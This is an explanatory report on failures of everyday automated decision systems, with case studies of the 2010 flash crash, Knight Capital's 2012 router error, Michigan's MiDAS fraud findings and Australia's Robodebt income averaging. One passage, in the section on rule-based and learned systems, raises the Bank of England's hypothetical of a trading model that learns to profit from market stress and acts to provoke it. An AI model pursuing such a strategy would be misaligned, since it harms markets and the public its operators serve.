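# The Costs of Failure in Widely Deployed AI Systems Below the Frontier

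## Which systems these are and what a failure can cost

Automated decision systems are computer programs that choose what a person sees, which shares to buy, what price to quote or whose benefit claim to investigate, without anyone approving each choice. In July 2024 a flawed update from the security firm CrowdStrike, whose software watches computers for signs of attack, caused a worldwide IT outage. The outage interrupted important banking and payment services, according to the Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025), though the fault was in a supplier's software.

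CrowdStrike's product is a non-frontier system, meaning an automated decision system in everyday use, usually built for one task, that is not a frontier model and does not depend on one. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Recommendation feeds, which pick the posts and videos each social network user sees, are also non-frontier systems, as are most trading programs, insurance pricing models, benefit-fraud detectors and vehicle controllers. Non-frontier systems can be very large. Meta (2026), the owner of Facebook and Instagram, counted 3.60 billion daily users across its apps in June 2026. Meta (2026) did not launch Muse Wonder, which its chief executive called "our first frontier model", until the following quarter.

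### A moving boundary

A model that was at the frontier in 2023 is ordinary by 2026. Developers are also adding newer components, such as language models, to older kinds of systems. They train language models on huge amounts of text to predict and produce more of it.

The change in feeds is easiest to see in advertising. Meta ranks advertisements with a large model named GEM, which it redesigned in late 2025. According to PPC Land's *Meta reports 26% revenue growth amid infrastructure spending surge*, each addition of data and computing power then brought twice the benefit it had before. GEM does one job and is not a frontier model, but Meta improves it by much the same method that produced frontier models.

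Trading firms have moved more slowly. Many use decision trees, which make predictions by repeatedly splitting the data, to improve the forecasts their algorithms act on. Some investment managers use generative AI to search social media posts for patterns worth trading on. In March 2026 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee found little evidence that financial firms were using more advanced forms of AI in core trading or lending decisions. One main reason, according to the Bank's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026), was that firms thought the risk of systems they could neither interpret nor predict exceeded the likely gain. The committee expected that assessment to change, perhaps quickly. A month earlier the EU's markets regulator, ESMA (2026), had written of the "extended use" of AI in algorithmic trading. The two statements are compatible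 if ESMA meant older techniques such as decision trees.

In doubtful cases, a system counts as non-frontier if it does not depend on a frontier model. This includes a trading program that scores news headlines with a small language model, but excludes a customer-service agent that passes every question to a frontier model.

### How far the systems reach

Meta's apps averaged 3.64 billion daily users in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Associated Press article *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (Veiga, 2026). That is an upper limit on the reach of Meta's feeds, because it includes people who only send messages on WhatsApp or Messenger. On a call with investors, Meta (2025) said better recommendations had increased time spent on Facebook by 5% and on Threads, its text-based network, by 10% in a single quarter.

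Estimates of how much stock trading is algorithmic depend on who counts as an algorithmic trader. *Ultrafast Extreme Events* (2025), a study of very fast price jumps, cites a figure of 92% of US stock volume for 2019. High-frequency traders, whose programs place and cancel orders in fractions of a second, had a smaller share, between 26% and 61% from 2006 to 2018. In Europe, ESMA examined 100 stocks in May 2013 and put their share at 24% to 43% of the value traded, depending on how it identified them, as the law firm CMS noted in *ESMA* (2014).

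India's National Stock Exchange is the world's largest derivatives exchange by contracts traded, with 51.3% of the world total in equity futures and options, according to NSE's *Market Pulse July 2026* (2026). Algorithms account for over half of the volume in its cash market for shares, according to Moneycontrol's *Co-location-based HFTs, global trading firms lead to 4x jump*. The share of cash turnover carried by systems that human dealers operate fell from more than 60% in the financial year 2015 to about 25.1% in 2026, Business Standard (2026) reported. Part of that fall came from ordinary investors switching to trading on their phones, not from growth in algorithmic trading.

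Learned models are also used in the lending, insurance and payment services that other businesses need to operate. Insurers widely use them to set prices, and some banks use them to score loan applications. In a 2024 survey of UK financial firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, 55% of AI uses involved some autonomous decision-making, though firms described only 2% as fully autonomous. About half of the respondents said they had only a "partial understanding" of the AI technologies they used. In the wider US economy, the share of companies with 250 or more employees that use AI rose from 33% in January 2026 to 42% in August, according to census data cited in *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). Those figures cover all kinds of AI, including frontier models.

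### Scale, speed and shared suppliers

If a fault in a feed with 3.64 billion daily users harms one user in a million each day, it harms 3,640 people a day. A clerk who handled fifty cases a day and erred at the same rate would make one mistake in about eighty working years. Different clerks also make different mistakes, so a supervisor or colleague may catch them, while a program repeats the same mistake wherever the same conditions arise.

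The faster a system acts, the less time people have to intervene. A trading program can place thousands of orders before a person has read the first alarm. Its firm may also be active in several markets. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) describes algorithmic trading firms as a major source of liquidity (the ready supply of buyers and sellers) that links fragmented markets. Those links normally keep prices consistent across markets, but they can presumably spread a disturbance just as well.

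The CrowdStrike outage spread so widely because many organizations shared a supplier. Financial firms tend to buy their most complex models from outside vendors, and even the models they build in-house may run on rented cloud computers. If one vendor fails and its customers cannot switch quickly, they all stop at once. A shared model can also harm its users in different ways. Saeri and colleagues imagine a hospital and a retailer that use the same image-recognition model and had no control over how the developer trained it. The hospital may miss skin cancers on darker skin, while the retailer may lose money to fraudsters who have learned to fool the model when they return goods.

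### Six failure modes

A failure mode is a distinct way in which a system goes wrong. Six of them cover most of the known cases.

- Coding or deployment error: people write a wrong instruction, or install a correct one badly. Knight Capital, a US trading firm, lost more than $400 million in under an hour in 2012 after a botched software installation.
- Proxy objective: the system pursues a measurable quantity in place of what its owners or users want. A feed that ranks videos by expected viewing time will promote some that people watch to the end and regret.
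- Distribution shift: the world changes, and the data behind a model no longer represent it. A trading model fitted to calm markets takes strange positions in turbulent ones.
- Interaction failure: several systems, each working as designed, react to one another and cause harm. Two programs that both sell when the price falls can drive it down between them.
- Misplaced human trust: people act on an output that they should have checked. Police arrest an innocent person because a facial-recognition program matched a photograph.
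- Correlated failure: many systems or decisions go wrong at once from a shared cause. Lenders that all build on one flawed open-source component misjudge the same borrowers.

Real events often combine these kinds of failure. The Bank of England describes a possible market shock in which funds hold similar positions because they use similar models. When prices drop, they must all sell, and each sale forces the next. The similar positions make this a correlated failure, and the chain of forced sales adds an interaction failure. In April 2026 the Bank told Parliament that it was running simulations of such "herding" by AI agents, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026).

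A remedy for one failure mode may do nothing for another. CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* explains that EU rules require firms to retest a trading algorithm after every material change and to show that their systems can withstand twice the message or trade volume of the previous six months. These tests should catch many coding errors, but they are much weaker against interaction failures because a firm doesn't have copies of other firms' programs to test with its own.

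### Who pays

If a faulty program sells shares worth $100 for $60, the firm that runs it loses $40. This is a private loss, a cost that falls on the firm or agency operating the system. But the buyer gains $40, so society as a whole is no poorer. Money that moves from one party to another in this way is a transfer. One example in the AI Incident Database, a public archive of reported failures, is a flash crash (a sudden collapse in market prices) in which "billions of dollars transfer between parties". Counting only the losses in such a crash overstates its cost to society.

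External costs fall on people who neither run the system nor receive compensation, such as a shopkeeper who cannot take card payments during a bank outage, or a manufacturer who pays more for a loan because a disorderly market has made lenders nervous. These costs are the hardest to measure because they rarely appear in anyone's accounts.

One payment can be both a private loss and a transfer. In August 2026 Meta reached an $18 billion settlement with 48 US states over the effects of social media on teenagers' mental health, and Veiga reports that the company took a $9.89 billion charge for it that quarter. Meta's shareholders lose the money, but for the country as a whole it only changes hands. Neither figure measures any harm the teenagers suffered, which remains an external cost except where the money reaches them.

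A firm deciding how much to spend on testing has good reason to count its own losses and much less reason to count losses that fall on others. The Bank of England made this point about AI agents, systems that pursue a goal by taking actions on their own. It said firms might profit from deploying them in payments and trading while the public bore more fraud or sharper market swings.

### Exposure and baseline

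An incident is an event in which an automated system is alleged to have caused harm or nearly done so. A count of incidents is of little use without the exposure, which is the amount of use over which failures occur. Suppose one fleet of driverless cars has 10 crashes in one million miles and another has 50 in 100 million. The second fleet has five times as many crashes but one-twentieth of the crash rate. Exposure here is miles driven. For a fraud detector it would be decisions made, and for a feed perhaps hours watched.

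The rate still has to be compared with a baseline, which is what would have happened without the system. The baseline is usually people doing the same task. If human drivers on the same streets would have crashed twice per million miles, the first fleet (ten crashes per million) is much more dangerous than they are, and the second (one per two million) is safer. The choice of baseline can be contentious. A feed could be compared with posts in chronological order or with no social network at all, and the two comparisons may lead to opposite conclusions. For trading programs, the baseline has its own costs, because a market without them would lose a major source of liquidity.

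Reports of failures are public far more often than figures for exposure, which the operators hold. Companies also disclose little about the risks. Saeri and colleagues coded public documents from 200 of the world's largest companies and found that 32 of the top 100 acknowledged no AI risk. They estimate that 62% of the largest 1,000 acknowledge none. They point out that not mentioning a risk is weak evidence of neglect, because a company may manage a risk without disclosing it. They also doubt that past incidents are a sufficient guide to future harm, because the systems change so quickly.

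Short records can hide tail risk, the part of expected loss that comes from rare, very large events. If a system causes small losses every month and a ruinous one about every thirty years, most ten-year records will show only the small losses.

### Rule-based, learned and mixed

Many of the best documented failures involved no machine learning. A rule-based system follows rules that people wrote, while a learned system has behaviour that its developers fitted to data. A case is mixed when both kinds of software shaped the harmful decision, as when a learned forecast feeds a fixed trading rule. According to the Bank of England, trading firms that use neural networks (learned models built from many simple connected units) mostly run them inside rule-based systems with a person involved. Each case is labelled by the part that failed, not by the whole product, so the CrowdStrike outage counts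 as rule-based even though the company also uses learned models to spot attacks.

Cases involving rule-based systems are good evidence about problems that don't depend on how the software reaches its answer. People sometimes install learned systems badly too, and officials can trust a learned score as blindly as one from a formula. With either kind of system, organizations can share a supplier and victims can go uncompensated.

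The evidence is weaker on how errors arise and how long they last. Engineers can usually trace a bad rule to a line of code, rerun it and correct it, but a learned system has no such line. A learned system may also overfit its training data, so that it does well in tests on historical data and badly in live use. Strictly speaking, distribution shift affects only fitted models, although written rules can also go out of date. Learned systems might even find harmful strategies that nobody wrote down. The Bank of England raises the possibility of a trading model that learns it profits from market stress and acts to make stress more likely. The Bank has not observed this, and no record of rule-based failures could show how probable it is.

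## Trading program failures, 2010 to 2012

Before 2010, many people believed that automated trading had improved markets. Competition among trading programs had narrowed the gap between buying and selling prices, and high-frequency traders often posted the best price in US shares. But they provided only about a quarter as much depth (the quantity available at or near that price) as other traders, and most had no duty to keep trading when conditions turned bad.

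An earlier warning came on 19 October 1987, when the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, fell 22.6%. Many pension funds were using portfolio insurance, a strategy in which they followed a computer model's rules for selling stock index futures (contracts whose value follows a group of shares) as share prices fell. The rules made sense for each fund on its own, but the sales pushed prices down, and the lower prices triggered more sales. Economists still disagree about how much of the crash this explains, partly because markets also fell in countries where hardly anyone used the strategy. US exchanges responded in 1988 with circuit breakers, rules that halt trading after a large fall.

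### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within 36 minutes. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees the share markets involved, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) oversees the futures markets. Their staffs published joint findings on 30 September. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* lists these findings and a preliminary version from May.

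Investors were already nervous about Europe that day. A mutual fund company, which the press identified as Waddell & Reed, wanted to protect its shareholdings against a further fall. At 2:32 p.m. it started to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The E-mini is a future on the S&P 500, an index of 500 large US companies, and trades only electronically, on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME).

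The company used a program set to sell 9% of the volume traded over the previous minute, regardless of price or time. The economist Donald Marron, in *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010), reproduces the staff's comparison with an earlier sale by the same company. The earlier sale combined manual trading with programs that considered price and time as well as volume, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell, compared with 20 minutes on 6 May.

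On an ordinary day, the program would have sold much more slowly under the 9% rule. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010), a study that informed the staff findings, reports that an average of about 2.4 million E-mini contracts traded per day over the previous three days, in sessions of 405 minutes, or about 5,900 a minute. At 9% of that pace, the program would have sold about 530 a minute and finished in roughly 2 hours 20 minutes. During the flash crash, however, volume per minute was nearly eight times what it had been earlier in the day.

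Much of the extra volume came from resale. High-frequency traders and other intermediaries bought many of the first contracts, but they rarely hold much for long, so they soon resold the contracts, often to one another. Every resale counted as volume, and the program responded to higher volume by selling faster.

Suppose, for example, that other traders exchange 1,000 contracts a minute among themselves, and the program starts by selling 90. If the buyers keep them, the minute's volume is 1,090 and the program sells 98 in the next minute. If each of the 90 instead changes hands 20 times before someone keeps it, they add 1,800 to the volume, which brings it to 2,800, and the program sells 252.

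| Times each contract changes hands | Sold in minute 1 | Minute 2 | Minute 3 | Minute 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 98 | 99 | 99 |
| 5 | 90 | 131 | 149 | 157 |
| 20 | 90 | 252 | 544 | 1,068 |

In the first two rows, sales level off at about 99 and 164 a minute. Above about 11 changes of hands (1 divided by 0.09), each contract sold adds more than one contract to the next minute's sales, and the selling accelerates until something interrupts it. Resale adds volume without bringing in buyers who want to keep the contracts. The rule used volume as a proxy for how much the market could absorb, and the staff warned that volume is an unreliable guide in volatile periods.

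Between 2:41 and 2:44 p.m., high-frequency traders traded nearly 140,000 contracts but sold only about 2,000 from their own holdings. They resold contracts most intensely just before prices hit bottom. Kirilenko and colleagues found that in about 14 seconds, these traders bought and sold over 27,000 contracts, about 49% of all trading, while their combined position changed by only about 200 contracts.

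Meanwhile, buyers were withdrawing. Many firms had set their programs to pause when prices moved unusually far, so that staff could check why. By 2:45:28 p.m., standing orders to buy E-minis totaled fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the level at the start of the day. The price had dropped 5.1% in 13 minutes. An automatic safeguard at CME then paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed, and by 3:08 p.m. the E-mini was nearly back to where it had started.

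Some individual shares fell much further. Traders who profit from price differences between markets had bought cheap futures and sold shares, which spread the selling pressure from futures to shares. Even after the E-mini began to recover, there were hardly any buyers for some shares and exchange-traded funds (funds that investors can trade like shares). Many of the sell orders came from small investors who had told their brokers to sell if the price fell to a certain level. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% above or below the security's 2:40 price. A few shares of large companies sold for a cent, because the only bids left were placeholders that dealers had posted to meet a requirement to quote a price.

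The selling program was rule-based, and the crash resulted mainly from interactions in the market. Questions about the role of learned trading models came up later, with the market fall of August 2024.

### How much the sale and the fast traders explain

CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, objected to the staff's account the day after it appeared. It said its markets had functioned properly throughout the day and the orders were genuine hedging. It also pointed out that the 75,000 contracts made up only 1.3% of the day's E-mini volume, and less than 9% of volume while the orders were running. In a later speech, CME Group added that the sale consisted of hundreds of smaller orders, placed by a common type of program designed to limit the effect of large sales on prices. It said more of these orders went through during the rally than during the fall.

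CME had an obvious interest in defending its market, but the staff's own figures support its last point. The program had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45 p.m. and sold the remaining 40,000 or so during the recovery. The percentages are much less persuasive. A program designed to sell 9% of volume will account for about 9% of it no matter how much damage it does, and resale increases total volume.

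The sale was far larger than what intermediaries were willing to hold. In the version of their paper published in 2017, Kirilenko and colleagues report that the combined net holdings of high-frequency traders and slower market makers never exceeded 6,000 contracts, less than a twelfth of the amount sold.

The program was one of many sellers. During the fall, investors who were reducing their exposure to the market sold about 83,600 contracts on balance, while those increasing it bought about 49,700. The gap of about 34,000 is close to what the program sold in those minutes, but this doesn't show that the crash would not have happened without the program, because the other traders might have behaved differently too. During the recovery, the first group sold about 110,000 contracts on balance and the second bought about the same number. Investors therefore sold more during the recovery than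 during the fall, though over a longer period, and prices still rose because the buyers had returned.

The public mostly blamed high-frequency trading. In a June 2010 survey, over 80% of US retail advisers named overreliance on computers and high-frequency trading as the main contributors to the day's volatility. Kirilenko and colleagues tested this with records of every E-mini trade. They used data from the three previous days to identify 16 accounts that traded extremely often and held small positions. In the 2014 version of their paper, they concluded that these traders did not cause the crash but made it worse.

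The paper's explanation starts with what high-frequency traders do on a normal day. When only a few contracts remain at the highest price buyers are offering, they sell into those orders before slower traders can, then offer to buy at the next price down. On 3 to 5 May they accounted for 34% of all aggressive selling, meaning sales that execute at once against a waiting order, and 55% of it in the last 100 contracts before a price drop. In a calm market this speeds up a price change by a few milliseconds. In a falling market it uses up the remaining buy orders faster and makes it riskier for slower dealers to keep trading. On 6 May their share of aggressive selling in those last 100 contracts fell to 39%, mostly because other traders were doing more of the same thing.

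The 2017 version is more cautious about causes. It reports that the relationship between holdings and prices did not change significantly for high-frequency traders as prices fell, but did for the slower market makers. There is therefore little sign that the high-frequency traders panicked or switched strategy. Under their usual strategy, they were unwilling to hold anywhere near the quantity on sale.

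In April 2015, US authorities charged Navinder Singh Sarao, a trader based in London, with manipulating the E-mini market. They alleged that he had placed large sell orders that he intended to cancel, including on the day of the crash. CME Group (2015) responded to the charges by repeating that the futures market had not caused the crash. Sarao pleaded guilty in 2016. His orders probably added to the pressure on prices, but how much is disputed.

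### What the flash crash cost

Accounts of the flash crash often say that it briefly erased about $1 trillion. That figure is a fall in market value, which is the latest share price multiplied by the number of shares. Owners kept nearly all of those shares during the crash.

Suppose a company has one million shares that last sold at $50, and a panicked shareholder sells 100 of them at $40. The company's market value drops by $10 million, but the sale transfers only $1,000 from the seller to the buyer, measured against the old price. If the price then returns to $50, the paper loss on the other 999,900 shares disappears.

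Money did move from sellers to buyers on 6 May, but far less than $1 trillion. If the mutual fund company's contracts sold for an average of 2.5% less than the 2:32 p.m. price, about half the largest fall, the company received about $100 million less than it would have at that price. That is one ten-thousandth of $1 trillion. Small investors whose automatic orders sold near the bottom also lost money to the buyers.

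Exchanges cancelled the trades that were at least 60% away from the 2:40 price. This undid the most extreme transfers, but the cutoff was arbitrary. An investor who had sold a $100 share for $40 got it back, while one who had sold it for $41 did not. Cancellation could also hurt people who had helped stop the fall. A trader who bought at $40 and quickly resold at $90 lost the purchase but still had to deliver the share, perhaps by buying another for $100. Traders who expect this have a reason not to trade during the next crash.

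There is little evidence of lasting economic damage. Kirilenko and colleagues thought that events of this kind temporarily shake some people's confidence but probably do little to impair how markets allocate resources and risk. They wanted to estimate what high-frequency traders' tactics cost slower market makers, a cost that could make markets more fragile. They could not, because the CFTC cut off academic access to the data after they published their first results.

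### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was one of the largest US brokers, handling about 10% of trading in US-listed shares. Its failure came from a coding and deployment error in a rule-based system, and it is unusually well documented because the SEC published the details in its order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

The fault was in an order router, a program that splits a customer's order into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges. The router contained a function named Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never removed. Power Peg relied on a counter to stop sending orders once the customer's order was full. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg. After that change, Power Peg would keep sending orders indefinitely if anything activated it.

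In July 2012 Knight prepared the router for a new New York Stock Exchange program for small investors. Programmers wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused the flag (a yes-or-no setting attached to an order) that had once activated the old code. Knight began installing the new code in stages on its eight servers on 27 July, but a technician missed one. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check. As a result, the flag activated the new code on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth.

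The first signs came before trading began on 1 August. From about 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent a group of employees 97 emails that mentioned the router and an error, "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, staff generally did not read them when they arrived, and nobody acted on them.

When the market opened at 9:30, the eighth server started sending orders and kept sending them after the customers' orders were filled. Another part of Knight's software had recorded that they were filled but did not pass this on to the router. Staff looked for the fault while the system was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, and those servers began to run Power Peg too.

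While processing 212 customer orders, the router obtained more than 4 million executions in about 45 minutes, covering 397 million shares in 154 stocks. The SEC's announcement of the case (2013) gives more than 4 million as the number of orders, not executions. Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want. It had also sold about $3.15 billion of shares that it did not own and would have to buy back.

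Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account in which the unwanted positions accumulated, but had not connected the limit to anything that could block orders. Senior staff saw the positions growing on a monitoring screen. The screen did not display the limits, sent no automatic alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy.

Knight lost more than $460 million, or about $10.2 million for each of the 45 minutes and $2.2 million for each customer order. These are averages, since the losses became final only when Knight got rid of the positions. The total was about 7% of the $6.65 billion in unwanted purchases and sales.

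Knight's shareholders bore most of the cost. The firm no longer had enough capital to operate comfortably, and within days a group of investors put in $400 million in exchange for a roughly 70% stake. Knight merged with a competitor, GETCO, the following year. Much of the $460 million Knight lost went to the traders on the other side of its trades.

Some outsiders also lost money. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading. Other people who traded those stocks that morning got better or worse prices than they otherwise would have, and the exchange cancelled trades in only six stocks. Nobody has published an estimate of these gains and losses.

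### The market access rule

The SEC fined Knight $12 million, about as much as the firm had lost every 70 seconds during the failure. It was the first case under the market access rule, which requires brokers that can send orders directly to exchanges to have automatic controls. These must block orders before they reach the market if they are erroneous or would take the firm or a customer past a preset financial limit. Brokers must also keep a written description of the controls and review them regularly, and the chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply with the rule.

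The SEC proposed the rule in January 2010, before the flash crash, and adopted it that November. It took effect in July 2011, with some requirements delayed until the end of November, and was fully in force when Knight failed. Even if it had been in force on 6 May 2010, it would probably have done little, because the mutual fund company meant to sell 75,000 contracts and the staff's account gives no indication that it exceeded a credit limit.

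The kind of control the rule required would have saved Knight a great deal of money. The unwanted positions grew by an average of almost $150 million a minute, so a firm-wide limit of, say, $100 million, linked to the router, would have stopped trading in under a minute. At the same 7% rate of loss, Knight would have lost about $7 million.

Knight had checked its compliance and decided that it met the rule. According to the SEC, Knight had mostly listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Knight also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks used leftover test data to quote live prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm fixed that problem without asking whether other systems could send bad orders. The SEC thought that a simple second check of the July installation could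 have prevented the event.

It is hard to tell how many such accidents the rule has prevented, because brokers do not publish the orders their controls block and AI incident databases contain hardly any trading events. Errors have continued. In 2015 Goldman Sachs paid $7 million to settle charges that it broke the rule in August 2013, when it sent about 16,000 mispriced options orders.

### Trading halts and circuit breakers

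Several kinds of halt now exist in US markets, and most of them were either missing or ineffective in these two events.

| Safeguard | On 6 May 2010 | On 1 August 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Market-wide halts, from 1988 | In force, but the fall was too small | In force, but the market as a whole barely moved |
| CME's pause in the E-mini | In force, and it worked | Did not apply to shares |
| Pauses in single shares, from June 2010 | Did not exist | In force, but only from 9:45 a.m. |
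| Price bands for single shares, from April 2013 | Did not exist | Did not exist |

In 2010 the lowest threshold for a market-wide trading halt was a 10% fall in the Dow, and the largest fall on 6 May was about 9%. Even a 10% fall would not have halted trading by then, because that threshold did not apply after 2:30 p.m. In 2013 regulators lowered it to 7% and switched to the S&P 500. The single-share pauses stopped trading in a share for five minutes if its price moved 10% within five minutes. They did not cover the first 15 minutes after the market opened, when Knight's router was already sending orders.

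CME's five-second pause is the best evidence that a short halt can help. It starts when a chain of automatic orders would push the price too far, which for the E-mini meant more than six index points. During the pause, traders could place, change and cancel orders but could not trade. An auction then set the reopening price. According to CME Group, the market reopened three-quarters of a point higher and rose more than 40 points in the next three minutes.

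That is only one event, and buyers might have returned without a pause. The pause also didn't help individual shares, many of which kept falling while the E-mini recovered. Kirilenko and colleagues nonetheless recommended wider use of short pauses followed by coordinated reopenings. They preferred this to taxes or limits on high-frequency trading because they expected the traders to pass on the cost of those measures, with the least sophisticated investors paying the most.

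Halts have had mixed results since then. On 24 August 2015 the new price bands led to more than 1,200 halts in US shares and funds. Dealers struggled to price some funds because the shares inside them had stopped trading. China introduced market-wide halts in January 2016 and suspended them within a week, after they had closed the market early on two of the first four days. Investors who expected a halt had a reason to sell before it stopped them from trading. US market-wide halts took effect four times in March 2020. Trading resumed in an orderly way each time, but prices kept falling until later that month. The pandemic had given investors good reasons to sell that a pause could not change. In May 2010 most prices had recovered within the hour, so a few seconds for buyers to return may have been enough.

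## Automated decisions on benefits and health care, from 2013

Knight Capital's shareholders paid for most of its mistake. When a benefits agency or a hospital uses a faulty system, most of the harm falls on the people the system assesses, who may not know that a program was involved.

Agencies adopted these systems to handle more cases with fewer staff. Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency had a 30-year-old mainframe and received a flood of claims after the recession of 2007 to 2009. Charette reports in *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System* that the agency planned to cut more than 400 jobs, about a third of its staff. Australia's government expected to recover billions of dollars in overpaid benefits, and the Dutch government wanted its anti-fraud work to pay for itself.

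Hospitals also had medical reasons for using these programs. Sepsis, an extreme reaction to infection that damages the organs, is a leading cause of death among US hospital patients, and early treatment saves lives. A program can check every patient's record many times a day, which nurses cannot do. Hospitals and insurers also bought risk scores to choose patients for extra care, hoping to prevent expensive emergencies.

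### Michigan's MiDAS

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) was a rule-based system that cost about $44 million and went live in October 2013. It searched up to six years of records for signs of fraud, then sent a questionnaire to the claimant's online account. Claimants had 10 days to answer. The agency had programmed chains of fixed rules, called "logic trees", that led to a finding of fraud if the claimant didn't reply. Certain multiple-choice answers did too, according to the federal appeals court opinion in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute*, published on FindLaw. A letter then gave the claimant 30 days to appeal before the agency could start taking wages and tax refunds.

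Many people saw neither message because they had stopped checking the account when their benefits ended or had since moved house. Calling the agency rarely helped. In one month of 2014 it received over 260,000 calls during business hours and left about 90% unanswered, according to Undark's *Government's Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges* (2020).

One faulty rule spread a worker's earnings evenly across the quarter. Kevin Grifka earned $9,407.13 in early 2015 before his employer laid him off in February. The agency divided that sum by the 13 weeks of the quarter and concluded that he had earned $723.62 every week, including the weeks when he was out of work and claiming benefits.

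Another rule treated the employer as right whenever employer and worker disagreed. Carmelita Colvin received a bill for over $13,000 after her former employer, a cleaning company, reported that she had quit. At a hearing in 2019, the employer acknowledged relying on second-hand accounts from two other workers. A judge dismissed the charge nearly six years after the agency made it. By then, a sheriff's office had turned Colvin down for a job because of the charge.

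The penalty for fraud was 400% of the benefits in question, the highest in the country. Someone who had received $10,000 had to repay it and pay another $40,000, plus interest.

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency later reviewed 62,784 unappealed findings made between October 2013 and August 2015, as reported in its *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). MiDAS had decided 40,195 of them without any staff involvement, and the agency reversed 85% of these. MiDAS had passed the other 22,589 to an investigator, and the agency reversed 44% of those. These rates imply about 44,000 wrong findings, or 70% of the total.

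The better-known error rate, 93%, comes from an earlier review of only some of the cases, as Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported. Kohl's *Automated Stategraft* applies that rate to all of the more than 60,000 findings, which overstates the error.

Human involvement helped less than one might expect because staff applied the same averaging rule. After half of the staff-assisted cases had been reviewed, averaging was the reason for 72% of the reversals, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017).

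The agency said in its defence that most people whose fraud findings it reversed really had been overpaid, but had not meant to cheat. It did not publish a count. Even if it was right, a fraud finding raised the debt for an honest $1,000 mistake from $1,000 to $5,000.

Officials also said in 2015 that the system was saving money, according to Michigan Public's *Michigan's unemployment system is an automated mess* (2015). Much of this money came from unemployed people. The agency's penalty-funded account grew from $3.1 million in 2011 to $155 million in 2016, according to a news article in the AI Incident Database, and legislators voted to use $10 million of it to balance the state budget.

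The agency's director from 2014 testified that MiDAS "did what we thought it was to do" and that staff had found no rule against fully automated decisions. But the US Department of Labor told the agency in September 2015 that an automated system may not make findings of fraud, a month after the agency had switched off that feature. One of the agency's lawyers testified that he had advised against the logic trees and that his advice was not followed, according to the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises*.

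In 2017 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency was refunding about $20.8 million to people whose fraud findings it had reversed. A separate $20 million settlement received final approval in January 2024, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024). About 3,000 people shared it, according to Carr's *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (2024), an average of roughly $6,700 each before legal fees. The agency had wrongly accused about 40,000 people. The settlement covered only those who had lost money without a chance to give their side, according to Michigan Public's *Judge OKs list of people eligible for $20 million unemployment fraud settlement* (2023).

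The settlement followed the Michigan Supreme Court's July 2022 ruling in *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* that claimants could sue the state for damages. Grant Bauserman had received a bill for $19,910 although he was entitled to all of his benefits. In a different lawsuit, a federal appeals court granted immunity to two of the agency's supervisors because no earlier case had clearly established that such notices and appeal procedures were unlawful.

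Michigan has since lowered the penalty to 100%. But Kohl, a law professor who has represented claimants, writes that the agency was still collecting from people who had missed the 30-day deadline, because it treats the findings against them as final.

### Robodebt

Robodebt, an Australian program that ran from July 2015 to November 2019, was also rule-based and made the same averaging error on a larger scale. Australian unemployment benefits depend on what a person earns in each fortnight, but the tax office's records generally showed a year's pay from each employer. The program spread that pay evenly over the period of employment, often the whole year, and compared the result with the earnings the person had reported.

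Dana is an invented warehouse worker under a simplified version of the rules. The full benefit is A$500 a fortnight. She can earn A$100 before the benefit falls, and each further dollar reduces it by 50 cents, so it reaches zero at earnings of A$1,100. In one year, Dana earns A$2,000 in each of 12 busy fortnights and claims nothing for them. She earns A$250 in each of eight quiet fortnights and finds no work in the other six. She reports everything correctly.

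Dana's pay for the year is A$26,000, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. At that level of earnings the benefit would be only A$50.

| Fortnights on benefit | Real earnings | Correct benefit | Benefit at average earnings | False overpayment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 quiet | A$250 | A$425 | A$50 | 8 × A$375 = A$3,000 |
| 6 without work | A$0 | A$500 | A$50 | 6 × A$450 = A$2,700 |

Dana now appears to owe A$5,700 out of the A$6,400 she received, though the true debt is zero.

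Averaging does no harm if earnings are steady. It would also have been harmless if Dana had claimed all year and earned between A$100 and A$1,100 every fortnight, because the overstatements and understatements would have cancelled out. The false debt arises mostly because the program moves pay from fortnights when Dana was not claiming into fortnights when she was. People with irregular work were therefore most at risk. Peter Whiteford, an expert witness for the later inquiry, explained in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that students were especially exposed because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide.

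Before Robodebt, staff generally treated a mismatch with tax records as a reason to investigate, and could ask employers for payslips. Under Robodebt, recipients had to supply the evidence themselves, sometimes for jobs they had left five years earlier. If they did not, the program used their averaged income.

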